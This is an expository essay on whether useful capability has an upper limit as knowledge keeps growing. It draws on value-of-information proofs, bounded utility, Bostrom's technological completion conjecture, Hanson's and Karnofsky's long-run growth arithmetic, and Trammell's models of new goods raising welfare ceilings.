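# Whether useful capability has an upper limit while knowledge keeps growing

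## What knowledge, capability and goals mean here

Useful capability has an upper limit if a civilization that never stops learning eventually reaches a point after which new knowledge no longer helps it get what it wants. Discovery looks endless, at least in mathematics, but that does not mean there is always something more worth being able to do. The question belongs to philosophy and economics, and people who have written about the far future disagree about whether such a limit exists. Forecasts of very long-run economic growth depend partly on the answer, as do most accounts of how a highly advanced civilization would spend its time.

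Imagine a village whose people want food, warmth and health, and want nothing else. The village has mathematicians, and the mathematicians never run out of theorems. For several generations their work pays for itself: with geometry the villagers lay out fields and drains, and with statistics they find out which seed yields more and which remedy works. Eventually the granary is full every winter, every house is warm, and nobody dies of anything a doctor could have treated. The next morning a mathematician proves another theorem. It is true, nobody knew it before, and it may well be beautiful, but it is hard to see what it does for people who want only food, warmth and health. (If the mathematicians want theorems for their own sake, the village has a fourth want and the case is a different one.)

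A real civilization might differ from the village because its wants are harder to satisfy or because it develops new ones as it learns. Most of the dispute is about these two possibilities.

### Three quantities that can move separately

Discussions of progress tend to conflate knowledge, capability and attainable value. Knowledge is the set of truths and methods a civilization has discovered, whether or not anyone has a use for them. Capability is the set of outcomes the civilization could bring about if it chose to. Attainable value (V) is the value of the best outcome it can choose given its present capability and knowledge. Measuring V requires a stated set of goals.

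When the village mathematicians prove a theorem about very large prime numbers, only knowledge grows. If the builders work out how to put up a tower a kilometre high, capability grows too, but V stays the same because the tower feeds and warms nobody. When a villager learns that one of two wells carries disease, V rises without any gain in capability, because the village could already drink from the clean well and only lacked a reason to choose it. Decision theorists call this gain the value of information, which is how much a piece of knowledge raises the expected value of the best choice. It is zero for a fact that doesn't lead to a better choice.

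Even a large scientific discovery may add little to capability. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), a paper on why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations, lists open problems in physics: the nature of dark matter and dark energy, the imbalance between matter and antimatter, and how to unify quantum mechanics with general relativity. Presumably there are others no one has noticed yet. Thermodynamics and electromagnetism transformed technology once physicists understood them, but the paper leaves open whether anything still undiscovered could have a comparable effect. This reflects ignorance more than it shows a limit, but it is reason enough not to infer how much capability is left to gain from how much science is left to do.

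### Why knowledge can count as endless

The usual reason comes from mathematical logic. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, where a machine could check whether a line is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that every such system that is free of contradiction and strong enough for a modest amount of arithmetic has an open statement, which is a statement in the system's own language that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. Either the statement or its negation is true, so some truth cannot be derived from the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that seven axioms about zero, counting, addition and multiplication are enough, and that Gödel's method mechanically produces an open statement from a description of the system. Mathematicians can add that statement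 as a new axiom if they have grounds to believe it. The enlarged system then settles it trivially but still meets the conditions of the theorem, so it has an open statement of its own, and the same is true after that one is added.

Any statement that one system leaves open can be proved in some other system, but no set of axioms is ever final. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the belief that some truths could never be proved at all as a common misunderstanding of the theorem. The theorem also doesn't apply to all of mathematics. Alfred Tarski showed that the elementary theory of Euclidean geometry is complete, meaning that its axioms settle every statement in its language, and that a mechanical procedure can decide each one. The village surveyors may therefore never need another axiom for their part of mathematics, while the number theorists always will for theirs. The supply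 of truths that need new axioms is endless, but a civilization with a finite amount of matter to write on could hold only finitely many of them at once.

A much easier way never to run out of discoveries is to keep computing the digits of pi. The decimals go on forever without repeating in a pattern, so there is always another one that nobody knows. According to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026), the companies StorageReview and Micron have now computed 314 trillion digits, in a run of nearly 110 days on a single server. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory use fifteen decimals for their most accurate work, steering spacecraft between planets. Rayman (2016) calculated in *How Many Decimals of Pi Do We Really Need?* that, for a circle with a radius of 20 billion miles, somewhat farther out than the most distant spacecraft has travelled, using fifteen decimals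 makes the circumference wrong by a little over half an inch. Thirty-seven decimals would give the circumference of the known universe to within the width of a hydrogen atom.

Nearly all of the 314 trillion digits are thus new knowledge with no bearing on any length anyone could measure. The computation was useful to Micron, which presented it as evidence that its storage hardware performs predictably over long periods, but another long calculation would presumably have tested the hardware equally well. Pi is an extreme case. It shows that knowledge can grow forever without useful knowledge also growing forever, but it doesn't show how much of what remains to be discovered resembles the digits of pi.

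### The technological completion conjecture

Capabilities might be limited even if there are endless truths to discover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) suggested in *The Future of Humanity* that humanity will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities" that technology could provide within physical law and material constraints, so long as scientific and technological development does not effectively stop. He called this the technological completion conjecture.

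He defined technology as the sum of "instrumentally useful culturally-transmissible information", which includes language, double-entry bookkeeping and sorting algorithms as well as the know-how for making tractors. Strictly speaking, an individual farmer's tractor is not technology, because it is a physical object that embodies the information. The distinction also matters for capability, because a village that knows exactly how to build a tractor but has no iron still cannot plough with one.

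Bostrom illustrates the conjecture with a large box of finite volume. The box is the space of basic capabilities, and research effort is sand poured into it. The way people pour the sand determines where it piles up first, but if they keep pouring, they will eventually fill the whole box. On this picture, a century's priorities affect the order in which capabilities arrive but have little effect on which ones eventually arrive. A neglected technology becomes easier to develop as instruments and general understanding improve, until even a tiny effort is enough.

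He also gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though research continues on other things. In later work he calls the end state technological maturity, which means having capabilities close to the most that anyone could feasibly achieve.

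Under Bostrom's definitions, discovery could continue after useful capability reaches its limit. His phrases "instrumentally useful" and "important basic capabilities" both depend on somebody's goals, because information is instrumentally useful only to someone with an aim it serves, and a capability is important only by some standard of importance. The latest digit of pi is information that people can transmit, but it is not technology on his definition unless someone has a use for it.

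The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has a wiki page called *Technological completion conjecture* that leaves out the words "important basic" and applies the conjecture to all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow. On that version, being able to carve any given theorem into the side of a mountain counts for as much as being able to cure malaria. It is also harder to see why the box should be finite, since Bostrom stipulates a finite volume in his analogy without arguing for it there. With "important basic" restored, the size of the box depends on what people care about, and if learning changes what they care about, the box could change size while it is being filled.

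Even a full box of capabilities would not guarantee a good life. Bostrom prefers "technological development" to "progress" because greater capability does not necessarily make things better, and he notes that having a capability does not determine whether or how people will use it. Similarly, V is the value of the best outcome a civilization could choose, but the civilization may choose a much worse one.

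### Fixed goals, changing goals and goals that people can satisfy

A final goal is something people want for its own sake. For the villagers, health is a final goal and clean water is a means to it. Goals are fixed when the standard for ranking outcomes stays the same as knowledge grows. A fixed standard can still apply to outcomes nobody has thought of yet. Villagers who had never heard of vaccination would count a village without measles as an improvement by their existing standard. Goals change when people who learn more adopt a different standard and so rank the same two outcomes differently.

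In practice, it can be hard to tell a new goal from a new good, meaning a product or activity that gives a kind of benefit no quantity of the older goods could supply. Suppose a villager invents the flute, and within a year everyone wants music. One description is that the villagers used to have three goals, food, warmth and health, and have now added music as a fourth. Another is that they always wanted whatever would make life pleasant, and food, warmth and health were the only sources of it they knew. In that case the flute is a new good that serves an old goal. The villagers behave the same way under either description, so an observer could not tell which is right by watching them.

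A satiable goal is one that people can meet completely, after which more of the same adds nothing. Warmth is an example, since adding another log to the fire in a comfortable room only makes things worse. A satiable goal that has been met may still take work to keep met. If a new blight attacks the crops, for instance, seed breeders have to work just to keep the granary full. An insatiable goal is one for which some further outcome would always be better. Health is satiable if it means freedom from disease, but insatiable if it means a longer life, since another year is always an improvement.

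An insatiable goal might seem to guarantee that V can grow without limit, but it doesn't. Suppose the first century of a villager's life is worth 1, the second adds 1/2, the third 1/4, and each later century adds half as much as the one before. After *n* centuries the total is

2 − 1/2^(*n*−1),

which rises for ever and never reaches 2. Another century is always better, so the goal is insatiable, and yet 2 is an upper limit, or B: the value that no outcome exceeds by the given goals. After ten centuries the villager already has all but about a thousandth of it. Saturation is the state in which further knowledge or capability adds almost nothing to V, and here it sets in although the goal is insatiable. It could also set in far below B. If physics or a shortage of materials held life to two centuries, V would stop at 1.5 however much the villagers went on to learn.

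### Four positions

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that capability levels off. In *The Age of Em*, he expects "substantial useful innovation" to end soon, by the standards of cosmic history. Business Insider reproduces the passage in *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*.

Philip Trammell, also an economist, argues that new kinds of goods raise the limit. People who want no more of any existing good may still benefit from a new one that no amount of the existing goods could replace.

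The physicist David Deutsch thinks that growing knowledge changes people's goals. If so, we could not use a list of today's wants to determine when discovery stops being useful.

The molecular biologist Gunther Stent expected discovery to become idle once people have what they want, no matter how many theorems remain unproved.

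## The case that useful capability has an upper limit

Hanson's view that capability levels off depends on what people are like and on how much matter they could ever reach. A more general argument depends on neither. It applies to a single decision-maker with fixed goals and assumes bounded utility, meaning that a numerical measure of value, determined by choices among gambles, never exceeds a finite upper limit B. If utility is bounded, only a limited number of later discoveries can add much to attainable value, however many are made.

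### Why free knowledge never makes the best choice worse

Suppose the villagers have to decide what to sow. Their old seed reliably gives a harvest worth 6. A trader offers a new seed that gives a harvest worth 10 if it suits their soil and 0 if it doesn't, which they think are equally likely. No harvest could be worth more than 10, so B is 10. The new seed is worth 5 on average, so they sow the old one. When outcomes are uncertain, V is the expected value of the best choice, which here is 6.

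Now suppose they can find out for certain, at no cost, whether the new seed suits the soil. Half the time the news will be good and they will get 10. The other half they will sow the old seed and get 6. Before they hear the answer, their prospects are worth

½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8,

so the value of the information is 2.

A soil test that is right 80% of the time is worth less. After a favourable result, the new seed has an 80% chance of growing and is worth 8, so they sow it. After an unfavourable result, the new seed is worth only 2, so they stay with the old seed, which is worth 6. They average 7 with the test and get 6 without it, so the test is worth 1.

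If the test is right only 60% of the time, a favourable result raises the new seed only to 6, the same as the old seed, and an unfavourable result lowers it to 4. The old seed is therefore at least as good a choice whatever the test shows, and V stays at 6. The villagers know more about their soil, but the knowledge is worth nothing to them because it can't lead them to a better choice.

A test that is worthless alone may become useful when combined with another. If the villagers have two such tests with unrelated errors, both will be favourable 26% of the time. When both are, the new seed is worth about 6.9 and the villagers should sow it, which raises V to 6.24. It is therefore risky to dismiss a discovery because it changes nothing today.

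The general proof follows the same steps. Let *k* stand for any report the villagers might receive, P(*k*) for its probability, and *a* for anything they could do. Then

Choosing an action *a* after learning *k* has an expected value at least as high as choosing without knowing *k*: Σ P(*k*) × max over *a* of E[value of *a*, given *k*] ≥ max over *a* of Σ P(*k*) × E[value of *a*, given *k*].

On the left, they hear the report and then choose the best act for it. On the right, they choose one act in advance and stick to it whatever the report is. The right-hand side equals the value of the best choice without any report, because averaging an act's value over all possible reports gives its original value. The left-hand side can't be smaller, because they can ignore the report. It is larger if there is some chance that the report would rightly change their choice. New options can't lower the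 value of the best choice either, because adding an act to a list can't lower the highest value on it.

The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known version of the proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Hosiasson had anticipated it in a 1931 paper, and Frank Ramsey in a note he never published, which is now in print as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision-maker, whatever their goals. Roughly, the worse source has to be equivalent to the better one with random errors mixed in. For example, if someone reversed a third of the 80% soil test's results at random, the villagers would be left with the equivalent of the 60% test.

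Good's proof depends on several conditions. The decision-maker must not have to pay for the knowledge or mind finding it out, as someone might mind learning how a novel ends before reading it. Finding out must not change the facts that the choice depends on, as it would if testing the soil ruined the field. The decision-maker must also revise probabilities by the standard rule, adopting the ones they had already assigned on the supposition that the report would come. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" and examines the presuppositions behind the proof.

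Some of these conditions can be relaxed. Graves (2022), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to people who learn something without becoming certain of it. But *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the result fails for people whose beliefs are imprecise, such as villagers who will say only that the seed has a 30% to 70% chance of growing. Under existing theories of how such people should decide, avoiding free evidence can be the better choice. So their V might fall as they learn, although it still couldn't go above B.

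### How a bound on value limits the number of important discoveries

If neither free knowledge nor new options can lower V, then V is like a staircase without any downward steps, and B is a ceiling over it. A quantity that never falls and never passes a ceiling must approach some limit, which may be the ceiling or something lower. If a certain number of discoveries each raise V by *e* or more, together they raise it by at least that number times *e*, and the whole rise cannot be more than B − V. So at most

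(B − V)/*e*

later discoveries can each add *e* or more.

The villagers start with V = 6 and B = 10, so at most four later discoveries can each add 1 or more, at most forty can each add 0.1 or more, and at most four thousand can each add 0.001 or more. Perfect knowledge of the soil brings them to 8. To reach 10, they also need a new capability, such as a way of treating the soil so that the new seed always grows.

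Here, "add" refers to the gain the villagers should expect before they make a discovery, averaged over everything it might reveal. A particular discovery can still lower their estimate of how well they can do. If the old seed were worth only 4, they would plan to sow the new one for an expected 5. Learning that the new seed doesn't suit their soil would lower their estimate to 4, but they would be better off for knowing, since otherwise they would have sown it and harvested nothing.

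### What the bound leaves open

The argument doesn't establish how quickly V approaches its limit. The four large gains could all come next year, or they could come a million years apart, with any number of useless theorems in between. The large gains also need not come before the small ones. So a civilization that has discovered nothing useful for a thousand years can't conclude from this argument that V is close to its limit. Estimating how quickly useful discoveries become rarer requires evidence about discoveries, or at least a model of them.

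It also permits endless strict improvement, as with the villager for whom each extra century of life is worth half as much as the one before. If we rescale that example to run from 0 to 1, a life of *n* centuries is worth 1 − 1/2^*n*. Somebody could object that the ceiling is only a matter of labelling, because assigning the number *n* to a life of *n* centuries removes the ceiling and keeps the same ranking.

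A ranking of outcomes is not enough once people have to choose between uncertain prospects. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, give the example of someone who prefers a 1% chance of one outcome to the certainty of another. To represent that preference, we have to count the first outcome as more than a hundred times as valuable as the second. Two people who rank the outcomes identically may disagree about whether the 1% chance is preferable.

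If people's choices among gambles fit the values 1 − 1/2^*n*, then once they have reached the tenth outcome, everything they have left to gain is worth 1/1,024. If they are offered a gamble that takes them to 1 if they win and 0 if they lose, they should accept at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing. People whose choices fit the values *n* would, at the tenth outcome, risk everything at even odds to reach the twenty-first. "Bounded" is meaningful only on a scale fixed by choices among gambles, where it is a claim about how much people would risk for what is left to gain.

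The proof also covers only one decision-maker, and a civilization may contain rivals. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that public information can leave everyone worse off by destroying the chance to share a risk. For example, suppose a farmer on a hill has a harvest only in wet years, a farmer in the valley has one only in dry years, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. A full harvest is worth 10 to either farmer, half a harvest is worth 7, and no harvest is worth 0. If they agree in the spring to split whatever grows, each is sure of 7. But if a reliable weather forecast comes out before they agree, the farmer who is going to have the harvest will refuse to share it. Before the forecast comes out, each farmer's expected value is then only 5.

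Extra options can do similar harm. If two villages that trade peacefully across a lake both learn to build raiding boats, each has to take people out of its fields to guard the shore. Neither can restore the old arrangement by deciding on its own not to raid. So the guarantee that V never falls applies to a civilization only to the extent that its members can choose together. The ceiling still holds for rivals, as long as each side's utility is bounded.

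The formal argument does not address whether people's goals really are bounded or how close people already are to the limit. Most of Hanson's case is an attempt to supply these missing facts.

### Hanson's argument from close substitutes

In a May 2010 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, challenged Hanson's repeated claim to him that people would discover all useful science and technology within the next million years because there is only so much to know. Caplan asked whether, by the same logic, people would run out of interesting art. One could answer that only science is finite, because science is about truth and art is about creativity, but Caplan wondered whether "useful" is more like "true" or more like "interesting". Even if science stood still, people might keep inventing new applications for it forever, and if so, it is hard to see why scientific questions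 should be less open-ended than art.

Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that he did not expect discovery to end, because the space of possible combinations is far too large to exhaust. He thinks our descendants will go on finding new stories, art and theorems in it, but he expects these new discoveries to have "very close value substitutes in billions of previous discoveries". He therefore thinks that within a million years innovation will have almost stopped adding value for creatures like us, at least compared with today's rate.

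A villager with time to learn a thousand songs in her life, in a village that already has ten million, would learn the thousand she likes best. If somebody then wrote a song better than any of them, she would learn it and drop the one she liked least, and her life would be better by the difference between the two. That gain would be small even if the new song were the best ever written, because the song it replaced was one of the best thousand out of ten million and she loved that one too.

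Here the benefit to her levels off while knowledge keeps growing, which fits the formal argument well. Each new song gives her another option, which never makes her worse off, but the gains must shrink if there is a limit to how much she can enjoy a song. Hanson adds a reason to think that people already choose, or soon will, from a very large stock of nearly equally good things.

Hanson grants that people may value novelty for its own sake, and may value having been the one to find something. But he doesn't think novelty can contribute much to growth, because the people who find the latest million novelties get about as much out of them as their ancestors got out of the million before. On this account, novelty provides a steady benefit, which could be a reason to keep discovering things even if life never gets any better as a result.

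He also considers creatures whose enjoyment would rise without limit as they found ever rarer combinations. He thinks it might be possible to make such creatures, but we are not like them and our sympathy with them is limited too, so the value that creatures like us can obtain is bounded. He does not expect them to evolve naturally in a competitive world. In his account, people came to value rare finds because finding them signalled useful abilities. If abilities have a limit, the value of signalling them should have one too, and much of that value is relative, since when one person gains status others lose it.

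Hanson supports this with evolutionary reasoning and an appeal to what people are like, but offers no measurements of how much people gain from the newest songs or theorems. The evolutionary argument seems weaker. Even if a taste for rare finds began as a way of showing off, it could have become one that people can satisfy more deeply than their ancestors needed to. The appeal to close substitutes is more convincing, at least for songs, because most people can think of songs they would hardly miss. It is less convincing for a first cure or a first flute, which had no close substitute when it appeared, and it would fail if new kinds of goods kept arriving.

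Hanson deliberately restricts the claim to creatures like us. He does so again years later in the passage from *The Age of Em* that Business Insider reproduces, which discusses value gains for "human-like psychologies". In effect, he holds the goals fixed, as the formal argument does.

### The growth arithmetic

Hanson's other argument is about quantities. Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, a post on Overcoming Bias, starts from a world economy that doubles about every fifteen years. Over ten thousand years it would double 667 times, which multiplies it by about 10^200. Our galaxy holds most of the mass within a million light years, and it has about 10^70 atoms. With some ten billion people to begin with, each atom would have to support the equivalent of

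10^10 × 10^200 / 10^70 = 10^140

people at today's standard of living. Alternatively it could support one person who lives 10^140 times as well, or some mixture of the two.

Slower growth only postpones the problem. An economy that doubled once a century for a million years would grow by a factor of about 10^3010. At Hanson's growth rate, the problem would arise well before ten thousand years. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) notes that after three thousand years at that rate, every atom in the galaxy would have to support one person's share of today's economy. In that time, people could have reached only a tiny part of the galaxy.

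Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a similar calculation in his essay *This Can't Go On*. He assumed growth of 2% a year and found that after 8,200 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support an economy several times the size of today's world economy. Some readers found this obviously absurd, and others asked why it should be impossible. He answered the second group in a follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. Sandberg and Manheim extend 2% growth to 100,000 years, roughly the time it would take to settle the galaxy.

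| Calculation | Growth | Duration | Economy grows by a factor of | Each atom would have to support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk | doubles every 15 years | 3,000 years | 10^60 | one person at today's standard |
| Karnofsky | 2% a year | 8,200 years | 3 × 10^70 | several of today's world economies |
| Overcoming Bias | doubles every 15 years | 10,000 years | 10^200 | 10^140 people at today's standard |
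| Sandberg and Manheim | 2% a year | 100,000 years | 10^860 | 10^790 of today's world economies |
| Overcoming Bias | doubles every century | 1,000,000 years | 10^3010 | 10^2950 people at today's standard |

Sandberg and Manheim also work backward from extravagant assumptions about how much value the galaxy could hold to the growth rate each would allow. If people turned the entire mass of the Milky Way into plutonium, which costs about five dollars a milligram, the return on everything humanity could invest today would be 0.075% a year over 100,000 years. If they turned it into human beings who needed no air or food and each produced a million dollars' worth of value a year, the return would be 0.08%. If each of those people produced as much as the whole world does now, it would be 0.1%. With a googol dollars (10^100) each, it would still be only 0.3%.

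Exponential growth eventually outpaces the supply of matter and space. Nobody can travel faster than light, so the region a civilization can reach grows at most with the cube of time. If value depends on the amount of matter or the volume of space, it can't grow faster than that in the long run.

But a falling growth rate does not imply an upper limit. If an economy adds the same amount every year, its growth rate sinks towards zero, but its size eventually passes any given level. Center on Long-Term Risk points out that the world economy grew by about half a trillion dollars a year in the 1960s and by about two trillion a year in the 2010s, in constant prices, although the percentage rate had fallen. Growth with the cube of time has no upper limit either. Much of that growth would consist of more people on more planets, though, which is not evidence about whether any one of them has more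 to gain from new knowledge.

If the arithmetic is right, economic growth cannot continue at familiar rates for more than a few thousand years. That is a strong conclusion about economics, but it supports an upper limit on useful capability only if there is also a limit to how much value people can get from a given amount of matter.

### Whether value per atom could be unlimited

Some critics thought Hanson was wrong to count atoms. Unenumerated's *Staving off the Cosmic Malthus* (2009) looked for more "room at the bottom", and a reader commenting on Overcoming Bias suggested counting photons instead. The reader estimated that the matter in the Sun could store about 10^97 bits if engineers learned to convert protons and neutrons into light. That is 40 orders of magnitude more than the number of atoms in the solar system, but an economy that doubles every fifteen years would use up that extra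 capacity in about 2,000 years.

Caplan's objection was more radical. Writing at Econlib (2009) the day before Hanson's post, he said that "Economics is about value, not matter" and asked why growth of 1% or even 10% a year couldn't continue forever inside simulations once virtual reality works well enough. We can't all be emperor of an infinite universe in the real world, he argued, but each of us could rule a simulated utopia, and hardly anyone would care whether it was accurate down to the microscopic level.

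Several readers answered that simulations run on physical computers. One, who signed as Matt, pointed out that with a finite amount of matter, people would eventually have to choose between running more minds and giving the existing minds richer surroundings. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer Caplan, who could accept that the number of possible simulations is finite and still hold that one of them is fantastically good.

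A comment on Overcoming Bias points out that physics limits how many distinguishable states a region of space can be in, but not how valuable any of those states are. Sandberg and Manheim argue from the same limits that value must still be finite. If a civilization can bring about only finitely many states of the world, then by any fixed standard one of them is the best, or several tie. As long as the standard gives each state a finite value, the value of the best state is the upper limit, B. They admit that they cannot refute someone who thinks the relevant physics will turn out to be wrong. Even if they are right, the argument shows that B exists but not how large it is. It could be just above the value of a contented villager's life or unimaginably higher.

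Hanson uses gambles to try to show that it is not unimaginably far. By his definition, someone with a standard of living 10^140 times subsistence could buy a subsistence living with 10^−140 of their income. Imagine a person at subsistence who values income by its square root, so that four times the income is worth twice as much. They can either take today's world average income, which is twenty times subsistence, for certain, or roll 69 ten-sided dice. If every die comes up 1, they get the standard of living that is 10^140 times subsistence. Otherwise they stay where they are.

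The square root of 10^140 is 10^70, and the chance of winning is 1 in 10^69, so rolling the dice is worth about 10. The certain improvement is worth the square root of 20, or about 4.5, so this person should roll the dice. Hanson assumes that no real person would, because no experience is so enjoyable that we would give up a large and certain improvement for so tiny a chance of it. He adds that films and video games already provide much of what virtual reality offers, and that better pictures and stories will improve on them, but not by a factor of 10^3000.

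The result depends heavily on valuing income by its square root. Hanson also mentions a person who values income by its fourth root, and gives 35 dice for that case, though the same calculation gives a maximum of 34. Someone who values income by its logarithm would be much more sensible, and would want a chance of at least 1 in 108 before giving up the certain improvement. Someone with bounded utility, who values an income of *x* times subsistence at 1 − 1/*x*, would want a chance of at least 95%.

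A defender of endless growth can therefore escape the absurd gamble by saying that further riches matter less and less, but this concedes most of the value claimed for that growth. For the person who values income by its logarithm, going from subsistence to 10^140 times subsistence is only 108 times as good as going from subsistence to today's world average. For the person with bounded utility, today's average already provides 95% of the value that any income could provide, so even thousands of years of further growth could add at most the remaining 5%.

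Caplan responded at Econlib (2009) with a more extreme case. Suppose the universe contains one person and a virtual reality machine in which whatever the person thinks happens. If this person regards virtual reality as a good substitute for the real thing, Caplan asked, why not say that their standard of living is infinitely greater than ours? Hanson replied in an addition to his post by asking what the person would give up for the machine if they started with roughly our standard of living. Would they gamble half their income on an arbitrarily small chance of playing god in it? Would they live on half their income for most of their life in return for an arbitrarily short time inside it? If they would refuse at some point, they do not value the machine infinitely.

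Econlib reader Jordan Amdahl gave another reason for doubt. Suppose the person in the machine has infinitely many preferences and satisfies the most important ones first. Each satisfied preference then adds less than the one before, and the total is infinite only if the gains shrink slowly enough. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit, unlike the sum of the long-lived villager's halving gains. Being able to satisfy every preference therefore doesn't determine whether the total is infinite.

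Karnofsky takes unlimited value per atom more seriously than Hanson does. He can imagine someone discovering an experience that the market values at 10^85 of today's dollars. If one person had that experience, the economy would be large enough to meet his figure of several world economies per atom, although only the roughly 10^28 atoms in that person's body would be doing anything remarkable. But the experience would have to be worth about 10^71 times the world's current annual output. Someone who valued it that highly and was neutral about risk would gladly accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. If there were one person for every atom in the galaxy and all of them took that gamble, they would probably all lose. Karnofsky concedes that risk-neutrality is a doubtful assumption, because someone might pay an enormous sum for something without being willing to die for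 a small chance of it.

Karnofsky then tries to be as generous as he can, supposing, implausibly, that the best second of your life was worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person living a year made up entirely of such seconds. He calculates that 2% annual growth would reach this level in 9,150 years. (He counts ten times too many seconds in a year, and the correct number gives roughly 9,000 years.) After another 1,200 years of the same growth, each of those people would need to have a year some 20 billion times better than that one.

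Karnofsky says that his argument was never meant as a mathematical proof and that 2% growth for ten thousand years is "possible in theory", but he asks for a positive reason to expect it. The trend is only a couple of centuries old, and growth has been speeding up over a longer stretch of history, which weakens the obvious reason, that the trend has held so far. By growth he means real gains in whatever is valuable about the world's output, so a rise in the numbers that left life the same wouldn't count.

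He thinks an economy of that size would require a fundamental change in human experience, because human bodies having human kinds of fun could not account for it. The most natural way to get there, in his view, would be to discover the principles behind what we value and then arrange matter to produce as much of it as possible. A civilization that understood those principles would probably get close to the limit quickly, rather than improve by 2% a year for thousands of years. If he is right, a very high upper limit would not keep new knowledge useful for much longer than a low one, because the discoveries that made the high limit reachable would also let a civilization reach it quickly.

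## The case that new kinds of goods raise the limit

At today's world average income, a person who values income at 1 − 1/*x* already has 95% of everything income could ever provide. That calculation, from the last section, assumes that income always buys the same things. Trammell thinks this is a mistake, because growth also brings goods that nobody could previously buy at any price, and a limit calculated for one set of goods may not hold for a larger set.

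### Any number of horses

In the talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society, the Golden Horde, whose only consumption good is the horse. If its economists studied how consumption affects well-being, they would probably find, as economists do now, that well-being rises with consumption but only towards an upper limit. Yet a middle-class life in a rich country today seems better than a life with any number of horses and nothing else.

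Trammell concludes that there is no single quantity of consumption that we can compare across centuries. If there were, and unlimited horses still left people worse off than a middle-class American, then either the American would be consuming more than an infinite amount or the horse owners would have been consuming nothing. Trammell rejects both possibilities.

Trammell's intuition is that a middle-class person today is still better off than a middle-class member of a society where everybody's horses have been multiplied by the same factor. He uses this comparison to answer the objection that a man with a million horses would have status like Genghis Khan's, which could make up for a lack of medicine. Trammell replies that this is the benefit of a positional good, something people value for how much of it they have compared with others. Multiplying everybody's horses equally removes that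 benefit.

The same comparison applies to a real place. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell claims that, for a person with typical preferences, unlimited amounts of the goods available in London in 1500 would be worse than enough of the goods available there in 2025. Someone who had only ever wanted horses might disagree. The word "typical" matters because both lives must be judged by one standard, and most readers will apply their own.

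An example that Trammell uses with the Stanford economist Charles Jones is less open to this doubt. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) begins with the banker Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s. Rothschild died at 58 of an infection that ten dollars' worth of antibiotics could probably cure today, according to a passage reproduced in Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*. He presumably wanted to live, but no amount of money could have bought him the cure. Trammell and Jones also suggest that another dollar of spending does nothing for Bill Gates or Jeff Bezos, although both gained from the invention of the smartphone.

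### A ceiling for each good

Trammell's model gives each good its own upper limit. The first unit of a good is worth nothing, and someone who consumes a larger amount *c* gets

(1 − 1/*c*^(η−1)) / (η − 1),

where η (eta) is a number above 1 that measures how fast the good saturates. However large *c* becomes, the good is never worth more than 1/(η − 1). The value of a person's consumption is the sum over all the goods. If *L* is the range of goods, which we can think of as the number of different kinds, the sum approaches

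*L*/(η − 1)

as the person gets more and more of every kind.

When η is 2, one good is worth 1 − 1/*c*, the same formula as in the income example. Now suppose that every good costs 1 per unit and that someone has *C* to spend. If they divide it equally among all the kinds, they get

*L*(1 − *L*/*C*).

A person with 1,000 to spend on one kind of good gets a utility of 0.999. Someone with only 10 to spend across two kinds gets 1.6, and so is better off with a hundredth of the money.

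Buying every kind is best as long as *C* is at least twice *L*. With less money, buying two units each of fewer kinds is better than buying less each of more kinds.

| Kinds of goods available | Value with 10 to spend | Value with 1,000 to spend | Limit with unlimited spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.996 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.975 | 5 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 250 | 500 |
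| 1,000 | 2.5 | 250 | 1,000 |

Someone with 10 to spend gains nothing from a sixth kind of good, because they can't afford two units of each. Nobody in this example can get more than *C*/4, however many kinds exist. Well-being can therefore grow without limit only if spending and the range of goods both do, and Trammell's conclusion includes both conditions. If a shortage of matter limits how many units a civilization can make for each person, as Hanson's arithmetic about atoms suggests, attainable value has an upper limit in this model too. But that limit may be far away. Someone with one kind of good and 1,000 to spend has almost reached the limit for that good, but could still become 250 times better off with enough new kinds.

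Trammell finds it very plausible that people in rich countries are close to the limit if the range of goods stays the same. He and Hanson hardly differ on that point.

The economist Ryo Horii arrived at a similar model while trying to explain why measured growth has been so steady. In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii (2025) assumes that inventors introduce a constant number of new goods a year and that each good has a ceiling on its value. Well-being eventually rises by about the same amount every year. Horii then measures the gain as the extra income people would need today, with only today's goods, to be as well off as people at a later date. That amount grows faster than exponentially and becomes infinite at a finite date, after which no income would make up for having only today's goods. With the parameter values from one of his numerical examples, measured growth is 2% a year and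 that date is less than 200 years away.

### When enough of the old goods can replace a new one

Economists were putting new products into growth models long before Trammell, but since at least a 1990 paper by Paul Romer, their standard formula has treated goods as substitutes. In one version, we take the square root of the amount of each good, add the roots and square the sum. One unit each of four goods gives 16, and so do four units each of two goods or 16 units of a single good. A person with only one of the four goods can still reach any total, but needs more of that good to do so.

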